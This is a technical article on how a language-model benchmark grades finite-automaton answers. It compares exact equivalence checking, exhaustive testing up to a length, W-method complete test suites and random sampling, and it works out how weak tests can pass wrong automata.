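No known method always avoids this. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) credits Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer with proving that equivalence of regular expressions is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, and most researchers doubt that any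 exists. Equivalence of NFAs is also PSPACE-complete. Demaine and colleagues note that the length bound for NFAs is exponential in their numbers of states, so exhaustive testing does not avoid the difficulty.

Checking equivalence can be hard even when the answer is small. If the correct answer appears to be "all strings", an automaton needs only one state, but checking that the reference expression matches every string is PSPACE-complete.

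These are worst cases, and many expressions are much easier. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* also reports a result by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt that equivalence can be decided in polynomial time if the expressions are unambiguous, meaning that each string matches in at most one way. The family above is unambiguous, because the required a must be at one particular place from the end. So a huge DFA does not by itself make equivalence hard to decide, as long as the program never builds it. The benchmark's worked example is ambiguous, since it contains b\*bb\*, which matches bb in two ways, but its smallest DFA has only five states.

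A program can also avoid building the whole DFA before it starts comparing. One technique, which goes back to Janusz Brzozowski, uses derivatives. The derivative of an expression with respect to a letter is an expression for whatever may still follow once that letter has been read. Write r for the expression in the third-to-last-letter exercise. Its derivative with respect to b is r again, since a leading b changes nothing. Its derivative with respect to a is

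r + (a+b)(a+b)

because after an a, either the condition remains to be met as before, or this a was the crucial letter and exactly two more must follow. Each derivative acts as a state, and it is accepting if it matches ε. The pair search can then run with a state of the artifact on one side and a derivative on the other, working out new derivatives only as it reaches them. Almeida and colleagues show that an existing method for comparing two expressions by their derivatives is the product construction in this form. They also extend the merging method to NFAs, creating sets of NFA states only as needed. A wrong answer will often fail after a few pairs, when most of the reference DFA does not yet exist.

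Even the crude approach is feasible for the benchmark's generated problems. Their reference DFAs have at most 256 states, so a 30-state artifact would give at most 7,680 state pairs.

Backreferences are a more serious obstacle. They let a pattern require that the exact text matched by an earlier part occur again. For example, `((a|b)*)\1` matches the strings made of two identical halves, such as abab. No DFA accepts this language, because it would have to keep track of a first half of any length with a fixed number of states. *Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2019) reports that the libraries of Java, Perl, Python and .NET all support the feature, and that it makes equivalence undecidable, even for expressions that refer back to only one group. Even deciding whether such an expression matches a given string is NP-complete, so a single test can be slow.

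Graders for these patterns have to use tests or partial methods, as do graders for SQL, the standard database query language, where equivalence is also undecidable in general. Exact checking is still possible when the engine supports backreferences but the reference doesn't use them. Shelat and colleagues run their references through Python's engine, but the expressions they print use only alternatives, concatenation and the star, so an exact checker can treat them as ordinary regular expressions.

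### What teaching tools do

University courses have had to grade automata in bulk for years, and their tools include both exact checkers and test-based graders.

Automata Tutor, an online system, uses decision procedures and a library of automata algorithms to grade constructions of finite automata. D'Antoni, Helfrich and colleagues (2020) report in *Automata Tutor v3* that the tool spared teachers from correcting 26,535 homework exercises in a course with about 950 students at the Technical University of Munich. Automata Tutor also grades pushdown automata, which add a stack to a finite automaton, and Turing machines, which add an unlimited tape. No algorithm decides equivalence for Turing machines or for pushdown automata in general. For these, as Kumar and colleagues explain, Automata Tutor tests randomly generated strings up to a configurable length and shows a counterexample if it finds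 one.

*FSM Builder* (Robson, Ruggerio and Erickson, 2024) describes a tool in which students in a course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign draw automata on screen. The course's earlier system checked equivalence exactly with the product construction. Student submissions were large enough for speed to matter, so the new tool uses an optimized version of the Hopcroft-Karp algorithm, which is also exact but faster. The course has 370 to 400 students each semester, and the developers had no efficiency problems with grading or feedback.

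FSM Builder also runs finite tests, but only to explain a verdict it has already reached. If the answer is wrong, the program checks all strings up to length 8 and shows the student the first ten that the machine misclassifies. If the machine classifies all of them correctly, the program finds a shortest counterexample with an extension of the equivalence algorithm. That counterexample must have at least nine letters, so a grader that checked only strings up to length 8 would have passed the answer.

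Partial credit in FSM Builder depends on a finite range of lengths too. Let k be the number of states in the smallest DFA for the reference language. For each length from 0 to 2k, the program divides the number of misclassified strings by the number of strings that the reference accepts (or by 1 if there are none), and then averages the results. By the length bound, this average is above zero for any wrong machine with at most k + 2 states. A larger wrong machine can have an average of zero. For instance, if the reference accepts everything, then k = 1, and a five-state machine that rejects only the strings of length 3 classifies every string up to length 2 correctly. Such a machine still cannot get full credit, because the program awards that only on the basis of the exact check.

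OpenFLAP, part of an electronic textbook, instead grades each submission on test strings that the instructor supplies, so its verdicts depend on how well the instructor has anticipated students' mistakes. Robson and colleagues consider this less robust than analysing the machines themselves. An earlier extension of the teaching program JFLAP does analyse the machines, using the same algorithm as FSM Builder.

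Kumar and colleagues built their grader on the theorem prover ACL2s, which combines some logical reasoning with automatically generated inputs and runs 1,000 tests by default. They acknowledge that the grader can report two automata as equivalent when they are not, and they expect this to happen more often with complex machines and with machines that differ on only a few strings. They accept this risk for the convenience of one interface that covers DFAs, pushdown automata and Turing machines, since only DFAs have an exact procedure. They list exact DFA checking as future work.

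Spot checks of the grader's results in a class of about 50 students found no false passes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that students' mistakes may be easy to expose. On average, more than 95% of the students got full credit on automatically graded problems, compared with fewer than 20% on problems graded by hand. Much of this gap probably comes from students resubmitting after they saw a counterexample. But false passes would also widen the gap, and spot checks can easily miss a few.

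The argument from a uniform interface does not apply to the benchmark, because every construction problem there asks for a DFA. An exact check also would not have required much new code. FSM Builder and the benchmark's grader are both written in Python, and FSM Builder relies on an open-source package that already converts regular expressions to NFAs, converts NFAs to DFAs, and compares the results.

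## Exhaustive testing up to a length

An exhaustive test runs the artifact and the reference on every string of up to k letters. If they always agree, the test proves bounded equivalence, meaning that no counterexample has k letters or fewer. A pass doesn't rule out a counterexample of length k + 1, so proving full equivalence requires a further fact, such as that k is at least m + n − 2 for machines with m and n states.

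The benchmark's grader stops at k = 6, although proving two 13-state machines equivalent can require k = 24. Testing up to a low limit may still catch nearly every wrong answer if mistakes tend to show up on short strings.

### The cost of each extra letter

An alphabet of s letters has sⁱ strings of length i, so an exhaustive test up to length k runs

1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ = (sᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (s − 1)

strings.

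| Longest string | 2 letters | 3 letters | 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 | 1,093 | 19,531 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 88,573 | 12,207,031 |
| 15 | 65,535 | 21,523,360 | 38,146,972,656 |

The work needed to test every string up to a given length therefore depends heavily on the size of the alphabet. It would make more sense to fix the number of strings and let the length vary. With a limit of 100,000 strings, a grader can test every string up to length 15 over two letters, length 10 over three and length 7 over five.

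The benchmark's random strings are at most 15 letters long. Over a two-letter alphabet, testing every string up to that length would take about 31 times as many runs as the grader makes now, but an ordinary laptop can finish them within seconds. The random tests could then use longer strings.

### The small scope hypothesis

Software testers face the same question with programs that take lists, trees or graphs as input, where there is usually no known input size at which passing every test proves the program correct. They often rely on the small scope hypothesis, which is that a high proportion of errors show up on at least one small input. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, credit the hypothesis to a 1996 paper by Daniel Jackson and Craig Damon. The scope is the limit on input size, such as the maximum number of nodes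 in a tree or, for automata, the maximum string length.

In 2003, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, published the fuller version of an experiment on this hypothesis. They took correct Java code for ten data structures and made 205 to 297 mutants of each, where a mutant is a copy with a small change such as < turned into <=. They then ran the original and every mutant on all valid inputs within a scope and counted a mutant as caught if it behaved differently from the original. Six of the ten structures give a fair picture of the results:

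| Data structure | Largest scope | Inputs at that scope | Caught one scope lower | Caught at the largest scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 7 | 58,175 | 99.59% | 99.59% |
| Search tree | 7 | 41,300 | 99.26% | 99.26% |
| Binomial heap | 7 | 2,577,984 | 95.89% | 96.91% |
| Name tree | 5 | 417,878 | 91.21% | 93.65% |
| Tree map | 7 | 12,754 | 89.76% | 89.76% |
| Fibonacci heap | 5 | 941,058 | 81.48% | 88.88% |

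Some mutants cannot be caught because the change does not affect what the code does. All the surviving Fibonacci heap mutants that Marinov and colleagues inspected were of this kind, so the real miss rates are lower than those in the table. But for five of the ten structures, the catch rate was still rising at the last step, and a tester who had stopped one scope earlier would have had no warning that the next scope would catch more mutants.

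Tests on small inputs can miss an error, as one of the search tree mutants shows. The original code moves down the tree in a loop, while the mutant goes back to the same node on every pass. The two behave identically if the loop runs at most once, as it always does on trees of up to four nodes. With five nodes the loop can run twice, and then the mutant never stops. Trees of up to four nodes had already exercised every line of the code, so full coverage did not imply that the scope was large enough.

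Marinov and colleagues also compared the exhaustive test with a random sample of the same size from the next larger scope. The exhaustive test caught more mutants for five structures and the random sample for two, with three ties. The exhaustive test never led by more than about one percentage point, while the random sample led by two points for the name tree and five for the Fibonacci heap, two of the structures for which the smaller scope was only 4. This suggests that exhaustive testing is slightly better when the scope is large enough and clearly worse when it is too small.

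*Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) reports a similar pattern for the tool WyQC, which did best at a medium scope on 23 of 31 benchmark programs. Each run was limited to 60 seconds, so larger scopes may have done worse partly because they ran out of time. WyQC never found a bug in 326 of the mutants. Nine of the 33 that were inspected by hand had detectable bugs, which would mean about 89 real misses if the sample is typical. For a tic-tac-toe program, the tool had no valid inputs until it considered arrays of size 9, so a smaller scope would have tested nothing.

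*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) examines a related question about tensor programs, which compute large arrays of numbers. It measures how many output positions are wrong when such a program has a bug. Of 226 bugs, all but 13 caused errors at every position sampled, and checking the first position alone exposed 218. However, the two rarest bugs affected only about 0.3% and 0.1% of positions. Checking positions in order failed to find them after 668 and 9,083 checks, respectively, while a heuristic search found them after 32 and 1,289. Most bugs are easy to find by any method, but finding the remaining few depends heavily on the order of the tests.

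The hypothesis concerns proportions of errors, so it does not justify calling any particular program correct. In the early 1990s Marie-Claude Gaudel and colleagues, who were developing a theory of testing from formal specifications, stated the missing assumption explicitly. Their regularity hypothesis is that if a given program is correct on every input up to size k, it is correct on every input. A tester who accepts a pass as proof must assume this for the program and k being tested. For two DFAs the assumption is a theorem when k ≥ m + n − 2, and for smaller k it may be true or false.

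Outside such classes, there may be no way to check the assumption. Oetsch and colleagues studied answer-set programs, which describe a problem by logical rules and leave a solver to find the solutions. They found that a rather small scope was often enough to catch all their mutants. But they also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every n, whether passing all tests of scope n implies correctness. This holds even for Horn programs, a simple subclass without negation. With such an algorithm, one could find a sufficient scope, run the finitely many tests, and so decide whether two Horn programs are equivalent, which is known to be undecidable.

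### Why random automata differ on short strings

For automata, there is also a mathematical reason to expect short counterexamples. Suppose we fix the transitions of two machines and toss a coin for each state to decide whether it accepts. Each string leads to one state in each machine, and those two states agree with probability 1/2. If ten strings lead to ten pairs of states, and no state appears in more than one pair, the machines agree on all ten with probability 1/1,024.

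The Soviet mathematicians Boris Trakhtenbrot and Janis Barzdin proved a general theorem of this kind, and Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, give a slightly stronger version. Take any transition graph with N states, however awkward, and label the states by coin tosses. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every two inequivalent states have a separating string of length at most

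2 log₂(N²/δ).

The logarithm comes from the coin tosses. A walk through r different states gives at least r/2 independent comparisons, so the chance that they all agree is at most 2^(−r/2). Setting r to the length in the formula makes this bound δ/N². There are fewer than N² pairs of states, so the chance that any pair remains unseparated is at most δ.

We can apply the theorem to grading by putting the states of both machines in one graph and looking at the two start states. For two machines with 1,000 states each and δ = 5%, if the machines differ, a counterexample of at most 52 letters exists with probability at least 95%, whereas the worst case is 1,998 letters. But for two 13-state machines the formula gives 27 letters, more than the 24 that are always enough. So the theorem explains why large random machines are easy to tell apart, but it does not justify a limit of six letters for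 machines of the benchmark's size. Typical counterexamples are probably much shorter than the theorem guarantees.

A more serious problem with applying it is that a language model's wrong answer is an attempt at the reference language, so its accepting states are not set by independent coin tosses. A more realistic case is an artifact that copies the reference except for one wrong transition. A string that exposes the error must reach the state where the transition starts, take the transition, and then continue with letters that separate the correct destination from the wrong one. Its length is the sum of these three parts, unless the continuation passes through the wrong transition again and cancels the difference. The error therefore tends to show up in short strings if short strings are enough to reach and separate the reference's states. In random transition graphs, states are also likely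 to be close to one another, so both conditions usually hold, but they can fail badly in problems that people design.

### Mistakes that appear only on long strings

A correct DFA for the exercise "accept every string that does not contain the word abbaababbab" tracks how much of the 11-letter word it has just read. This takes 12 states, including a rejecting state for strings that contain the whole word. If a model returns a one-state machine that accepts everything, the shortest counterexample is the forbidden word itself, so the machine passes an exhaustive test of all 2,047 strings up to length 10. At length 11 it is wrong on one string out of 2,048. The first difference between a 12-state machine and a one-state machine cannot come later than this, since 12 + 1 − 2 = 11.

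Neither machine is unusually large. Shelat and colleagues classify problems whose smallest DFA has 6 to 12 states as medium, and some of their handwritten problems use forbidden substrings. The artifact's mistake, ignoring a condition, is also ordinary.

Counting problems can hide errors in the same way. If the number of a's must be a multiple of 7, the correct machine is a cycle of seven states. If a model builds a cycle of eight instead, its machine is still right on every string of up to six letters, because both machines accept such a string only if it has no a's. They first differ on aaaaaaa, which is one letter longer than the benchmark's exhaustive test covers. If the question instead requires the eighth-to-last letter to be a, a machine that rejects everything is right on every string of up to seven letters. The test is too small to contain any string that the reference accepts, which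 is the automaton version of the tic-tac-toe problem.

Exhaustive testing finds the errors printed in the benchmark paper much earlier. The three wrong answers to the fourth-to-last-letter problem fail on strings of three or four letters. Shelat and colleagues also print a wrong DFA that a model produced for b(a+b)\*ab by the derivative method. It accepts bb, the seventh string in the test order, because it requires a final b but not the a before it. These errors come from misreading a condition, and they affect a large share of all strings.

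But these examples cannot show that deep errors are rare. Shelat and colleagues built their catalogue of recurring faults from more than 500 DFAs they had identified as incorrect. A DFA that first errs on a string of length 20 was less likely to be included, because the grader might have passed it. To measure how often deep errors occur, someone would have to run an exact equivalence check on the answers that passed.

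### Machines whose inside is hidden

A grader sometimes has no access to the artifact's states. For example, the artifact may be a compiled program, or a pattern in a notation that no one can convert to a DFA. The grader can then only supply strings and observe the results. Edward Moore studied this situation in a 1956 paper on thought experiments with sequential machines and showed that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine if there is no limit on its number of states. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) attribute this to a weakness shared by all fixed lists of strings, which is that a machine can go wrong just after the longest test ends.

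If the number of states is limited, a finite test can be complete, but it may have to be very large. Moore's example was the combination lock, a machine that reacts to only one sequence of inputs. Ron and Rubinfeld use such machines to show that learning automata exactly can take exponential time. Every wrong combination produces the same output, so the learner can't tell how close it is. The forbidden-word machine is a combination lock whose combination is the 11-letter word.

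Grading is easier than learning because the grader knows the reference. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found how to use that knowledge. Their construction, the W-method, produces a complete test suite: a finite set of strings that no wrong artifact of a stated class can pass. Here the class is all machines with at most k more states than the reference. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, state the method for DFAs with two ingredients:

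- C, a state cover, contains the empty string and, for every state of the reference, a string that leads to it (an access string).
- W, a characterisation set, contains the empty string and, for every two inequivalent states of the reference, a string that separates them.

The suite is C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W. Each test consists of an access string, then up to k + 1 arbitrary letters, then a string from W.

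The proof is short if the reference has n states and no two of them are equivalent.

1. In the reference, the strings in W separate the n states that the access strings reach. An artifact that passes gives the same results, so its access strings also lead to n different states.
2. The artifact has at most k other states. As long as some reachable state has not been found, one more letter from the known states must find a new one. An access string followed by at most k letters therefore reaches every state of the artifact that any string can reach.
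3. One further letter covers every transition out of those states. The strings from W then identify the reference state that corresponds to the transition's destination. Since all the results agree, every transition in the artifact matches one in the reference, and the machines are equivalent.

### A complete test suite worked by hand

Kocsis and colleagues illustrate the ingredients with a smaller version of the third-to-last-letter exercise, in which the second-to-last letter must be a. The reference has four states, one for each combination of the last two letters. The access strings are ε, a, aa and ab, and W consists of ε and a. The empty string separates accepting states from rejecting ones. Within each group, reading a leads from one state to an accepting state and from the other to a rejecting state.

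For artifacts of at most four states, k is 0, so each test has at most one arbitrary letter in the middle. After removing duplicates, 14 strings remain:

ε, a, b, aa, ab, ba, aaa, aab, aba, abb, aaaa, aaba, abaa, abba

An exhaustive test up to the general length bound of 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 would need 127 strings for the same guarantee.

Suppose an artifact has the right four states but one wrong transition. After ab, the letter b leads to the state for "the last two letters were ba" instead of the state for bb. Both states reject, so the artifact correctly rejects abb. On abba, however, it ends in the state for aa and accepts, although the second-to-last letter is b. The suite includes abba because abb takes the wrong transition and the final a, which comes from W, distinguishes the state for ba from the state for bb.

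The same construction works for the third-to-last-letter exercise. The eight access strings are ε, a, aa, ab, aaa, aab, aba and abb, and W is {ε, a, aa}, because reading two more letters reveals all three letters that a state records. The suite for artifacts of at most eight states has 35 strings, and the longest has six letters: three to reach a state, one to take a transition and two to identify the destination.

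The benchmark's exhaustive test contains all 35 of these strings, so for this exercise a pass proves that an artifact of at most eight states is correct. GPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini all returned eight-state machines, so their test results were enough for the program to label them correct without the word "likely".

The argument gives a general rule. Let c be the length of the longest access string and w the length of the longest string in W. Then an exhaustive test up to length c + w + k + 1 is a proof for every artifact with at most k more states than the reference. The bound m + n − 2 has to cover the worst possible reference, while this one uses the reference at hand. For the third-to-last-letter exercise the difference is large:

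| Artifact's states | W-method suite | Exhaustive test up to c + w + k + 1 | Exhaustive test up to m + n − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 8 | 35 strings | 127 strings | 32,767 strings |
| at most 9 | 71 strings | 255 strings | 65,535 strings |
| at most 12 | 575 strings | 2,047 strings | 524,287 strings |
| at most 16 | 9,215 strings | 32,767 strings | 8,388,607 strings |

In this exercise most of the saving comes from the shorter length, because the states are quick to reach and to separate. For the forbidden-word reference, however, reaching the rejecting state takes 11 letters and separating some of the other states takes 10, so the longest test has 22 letters even for artifacts of at most 12 states. An exhaustive test up to that length has 8,388,607 strings. The suite has no more than 12 × 3 × 11 = 396, because each string joins one of 12 access strings (the prefixes of the forbidden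 word), at most one letter, and one of the word's 11 proper suffixes (including ε), which can serve as W. One of these strings is the forbidden word, so the machine that accepts everything fails.

The test suite grows quickly with the number of extra states, k, because its middle part contains every string of up to k + 1 letters. GPT-5.1's answer to the fourth-to-last-letter problem has 16 more states than necessary. Any W-method suite for a machine of that size contains at least 262,143 strings, while the product construction checks at most 561 pairs of states.

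### Suites that cover larger machines

This growth limits the W-method in the black-box setting, where the tester has to guess k. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, so testers usually have no good reason to expect only two or three extra states. In 1964, Frederick Hennie already called for test methods that would remain practical when the number of states might increase appreciably.

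Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the implementation lies within k letters of a state that some access string reaches, instead of limiting the number of extra states. For a model of the FreeBSD TCP server with 55 states and 13 possible inputs, k = 2 allows machines with up to 9,309 states. The W-method's suites are complete for this much larger class without any added tests, because the proof above uses the limit on the number of states only to ensure that every state is within k letters of one reached by an access string. For the third-to-last-letter exercise, the 71 strings for k = 1 therefore rule out all wrong machines with at most nine states and many with up to 17.

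Some newer methods produce smaller test suites but lose this property. For a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again after a push, the SPYH method needs only five test sequences to rule out every wrong machine with at most three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a five-state machine, with each state within one input of an access string, that passes all five tests but fails on the sequence coin, push, coin, push. They found similar counterexamples for two related methods, H and SPY. The Wp and HSI methods, however, keep the stronger guarantee. They refine the W-method by choosing separating strings for each state individually.

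It is an open question how often real faults satisfy the new assumption for a small k. Vaandrager and Melse cite one encouraging experiment, in which Felix Hübner and colleagues planted errors in software for a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W and Wp methods caught significantly more of these errors than conventional random testing, even when the faulty system was outside the class for which the suite was complete.

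Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic automata and to weighted automata, which assign each string a number instead of a yes or no. The class of machines their tests cover need not be defined simply by a limit on the number of states. A grader could use this to build complete test suites for questions that ask for an NFA, for which deciding exact equivalence is PSPACE-complete. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about the automaton being graded that the tests cannot confirm.

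## Random sampling of longer inputs

An exhaustive test covers only strings up to a length limit, and a complete test suite needs a limit on the artifact's number of states. Random sampling avoids both restrictions. The grader draws longer strings at random and compares the artifact with the reference on each one. If the two agree on every sampled string, the grader can put an upper limit on how often they differ, but only for strings drawn in the same way.

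### The mismatch rate

Suppose a grader draws its test strings independently from a fixed probability distribution. The mismatch rate, q, is the probability that a single draw is a counterexample. Each draw misses with probability 1 − q, so the probability that n draws all miss is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

An artifact that is wrong on one draw in a thousand therefore gets through 2,000 draws with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%.

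In practice the grader does not know q, but can use a clean run to bound it by finding the mismatch rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n draws without a mismatch, 3/n is an upper limit on the mismatch rate with 95% confidence. For 2,000 draws the limit is 0.15%. The 95% is not the probability that the artifact is correct, because that probability also depends on how common wrong artifacts are.

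To choose the sample size in advance, fix a tolerable mismatch rate t and an acceptable risk d of passing an artifact whose rate is higher. Since 1 − t is at most exp(−t), the chance that n draws all miss such an artifact is at most exp(−tn). This is no more than d if

n ≥ (1/t) ln(1/d).

For t = 0.001 and d = 0.05, that is 1,000 × 2.9957, or 2,996 draws after rounding up.

| Tolerable mismatch rate | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence |
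|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 0.01% | 29,958 | 46,052 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more draws, and lowering the limit on the mismatch rate tenfold takes ten times as many draws. No finite number of draws lowers that limit to zero, which equivalence would require.

These figures apply to one artifact at a time. Suppose a benchmark has 180 answers, and its designers accept at most a 5% risk that any answer with a mismatch rate above 0.1% passes. They then have to divide d by 180, so each answer needs 8,189 draws.

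### Angluin's substitute for an equivalence check

The same formula has long been used in the theory of learning automata. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) presents an algorithm that learns an unknown DFA from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes a complete DFA, and the answer is "yes" or a counterexample.

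Some teachers, such as human experts, find equivalence queries hard to answer. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin describes random testing as a practical substitute and traces the idea to a 1976 method for learning grammars by Knobe and Knobe. The learner draws labelled strings at random and checks its proposal against each. It uses the first disagreement as the counterexample. If it finds none, it proceeds as if the teacher had answered "yes".

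A learner may make many proposals, and each wrong one is another chance to get a false "yes". Angluin therefore increases the number of draws each time. In the notation used above, the i-th proposal gets

(1/t) (ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

draws, rounded up. The extra term reduces the risk at the i-th proposal to d/2ⁱ, and d/2 + d/4 + d/8 + … adds up to d, however many proposals there are. With t = 0.001 and d = 0.05, the first proposal needs 3,689 draws and the tenth needs 9,928. (Papers usually write ε for t and δ for d, but *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses δ for the confidence, so its version of the formula has 1 − δ in place of δ.)

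The same applies to a grader that lets a model revise its answer. Shelat and colleagues gave a model up to three hints after a wrong answer, so it could submit up to four DFAs for one problem. By Angluin's formula, testing the fourth DFA would require 5,769 fresh draws.

Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) contrasts it with exact identification, which a learner with true equivalence queries has to achieve. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) points out that a learner that uses sampling can stop too early, when two different languages agree on every sampled input.

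In one of Angluin's examples, the unknown language contains a single secret binary string of length n. Finding it by equivalence queries alone can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, but the number of random draws needed for the PAC guarantee grows only in proportion to n. Fewer draws are enough because a learner that never draws the secret string may name any other string it has not drawn. If n = 20 and all strings are equally likely, a wrong guess differs from the true language on only two of 1,048,576 strings, so it easily meets the PAC standard.

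### What the benchmark's code draws

The program of Shelat and colleagues draws a random string by picking a length from 0 to 15, with all 16 lengths equally likely, and then picking each letter at random. It repeats this, discarding duplicates, until it has 2,000 strings.

With a two-letter alphabet, many draws are repeats, since one in 16 produces the empty string and another one in 16 produces either a or b. The loop therefore needs about 3,915 draws on average to collect 2,000 distinct strings. About 125 of these have at most six letters, and the exhaustive test already covers them. The other 1,875 or so are new, so the program tests an artifact on about 2,002 strings in all.

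Each length receives about 3,915/16 ≈ 245 draws. Since there are 2ᴸ strings of length L, a particular one stays out of the sample with probability of about exp(−245/2ᴸ). This gives the expected coverage:

| Length | Strings of that length | Strings in the sample | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 109 | 85% |
| 8 | 256 | 158 | 62% |
| 9 | 512 | 195 | 38% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 218 | 21% |
| 11 | 2,048 | 231 | 11% |
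| 12 | 4,096 | 238 | 5.8% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 241 | 2.9% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 243 | 1.5% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 244 | 0.7% |

For a two-letter alphabet, the sample covers about 3% of the 65,408 strings with lengths from 7 to 15. For a three-letter alphabet, it covers about 1,600 of the 21.5 million strings in that range.

Choosing the length first strongly favours short strings. If the program had drawn 2,000 strings uniformly from all those with 7 to 15 letters, about four would have had length 7 and about 1,000 length 15.

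### An error on whole lengths and an error on one word

Two pairs of machines from earlier sections agree on every string of up to six letters, so only the random strings can separate them. The first pair is the machines that count letters in cycles of four and five. Up to length 15, they disagree on exactly the strings of length 7, 8, 11, 13 or 15. These are five of the 16 lengths, so q = 5/16. Ten draws would all miss with probability (11/16)¹⁰, about 2.4%. The full sample contains nearly 1,000 counterexamples, and the program stops after finding 100.

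The second pair is the DFA that rejects every string containing abbaababbab and the one-state machine that accepts everything. The counterexamples are the strings that contain the forbidden word. In a string of L letters, the word can start at L − 10 places, and the other L − 11 letters are free. This gives

(L − 10) × 2ᴸ⁻¹¹

counterexamples of length L. The formula counts no string twice for L up to 15, because two copies of this word can share at most two letters and so need a string of at least 20.

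Dividing by 2ᴸ shows that counterexamples make up (L − 10)/2,048 of the strings of length L. Lengths 11 to 15 contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts in 2,048, and the program picks each length with probability 1/16. So

q = (1/16) × (15/2,048) = 15/32,768 ≈ 0.046%,

and the chance that 3,915 draws all miss is (1 − q)³⁹¹⁵ ≈ exp(−1.79) ≈ 17%. Discarding repeats does not affect this calculation, because a repeat of a string that was not a counterexample is simply another miss. (The script fixes its random seed, so the 17% describes what would happen with a freshly chosen one.)

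If the forbidden word has 13 letters and does not overlap itself, only lengths 13, 14 and 15 contribute, with 1, 2 and 3 parts in 8,192. Then q = 6/131,072 and the chance of escape is exp(−0.18), or about 84%. The same calculation for other lengths shows how quickly the random test loses its power:

| Letters in the forbidden word | Mismatch rate | Chance that "accept everything" passes |
|---|---|---|
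| 10 | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| 11 | 0.046% | 17% |
| 12 | 0.015% | 55% |
| 13 | 0.0046% | 84% |
| 14 | 0.0011% | 96% |
| 15 | 0.0002% | 99% |

This is consistent with the rule of three. After 3,915 draws with no mismatches, the 95% upper limit on the mismatch rate is about 0.077%, and the rate in every row from 11 letters down is below that limit.

Taking more draws is an inefficient way to find such errors. Catching the 13-letter error with 95% probability would take about 65,440 draws, which would produce about 17,000 different strings. There are only 65,535 strings of up to 15 letters, and running all of them would catch the error with certainty.

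### The distribution decides what the guarantee means

There is no uniform distribution over an infinite set of strings, so the grader has to choose a distribution to sample from. The mismatch rate depends on that choice as well as on the two machines. An upper limit of 0.15% on the mismatch rate under one distribution does not imply any limit under another distribution that favours different strings.

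Clun, Shin and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in evaluating programs that infer automata from records of software behavior (*Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality*). Researchers usually score an inferred automaton against a reference by random walks. A walk begins at the start state and follows random transitions. Whenever it reaches an accepting state, it stops with some fixed probability. Walks through the inferred automaton estimate precision, the share of the strings it accepts that the reference also accepts. Walks through the reference estimate recall, the share of the reference's strings that the inferred automaton accepts.

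In one example from Clun and colleagues, the reference automaton requires strings of two or more letters to begin with ab, whereas the inferred automaton allows any of five letters after the a. At each such length, the reference therefore accepts exactly one in five of the strings that the inferred automaton accepts. The estimated precision ranged from 100% to 20% as Clun and colleagues varied the probability of stopping the random walks that generated the strings. It was 100% when walks always stopped at once, because they produced only the empty string, which both automata accept.

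Across the 82 pairs of automata, the walks averaged 2 letters with a stopping probability of 0.5 and 49 letters with 0.02. Switching between these settings changed the same automaton's precision by an average of 36 percentage points and its recall by 52. Each estimate already used about 100,000 strings, so drawing more would not have made the estimates from the two settings agree.

The benchmark chooses every letter uniformly, which at least makes the distribution independent of how the machines are built. But for many languages, long random strings are almost never in the language. In the benchmark's fourth-to-last-letter problem, 27% of the strings with 7 letters are in the language, but only 5% of those with 15 letters are, which is still enough to test both kinds of error.

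Random sampling works much worse on the problem about the Ruy Lopez chess opening. Each symbol names a player, a piece and a square, so there are up to 2 × 6 × 64 = 768 symbols. With 768 symbols, a random string of five matches a given sequence of five moves with probability 1/768⁵, about one in 267 trillion. If a grader tested this problem with uniformly drawn symbols, a machine that rejected every string would almost certainly pass.

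### Counting instead of sampling

When both machines are DFAs, we can calculate how often they disagree instead of estimating it. Clun and colleagues build three automata: one for the strings that both machines accept, one for those that only the inferred machine accepts, and one for those that only the reference accepts. They then count the strings of each length in all three languages and calculate precision and recall exactly.

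They do the counting with generating functions. A generating function is a power series in which the coefficient of zⁿ is the number of strings of length n. The expression for the third-to-last-letter exercise, (a+b)\*a(a+b)(a+b), shows how this works. A single letter contributes z and a choice of two letters contributes 2z. Concatenation becomes multiplication, and the star of a part with function A(z) becomes 1/(1 − A(z)). This gives

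z × 2z × 2z / (1 − 2z) = 4z³ / (1 − 2z) = 4z³ + 8z⁴ + 16z⁵ + …

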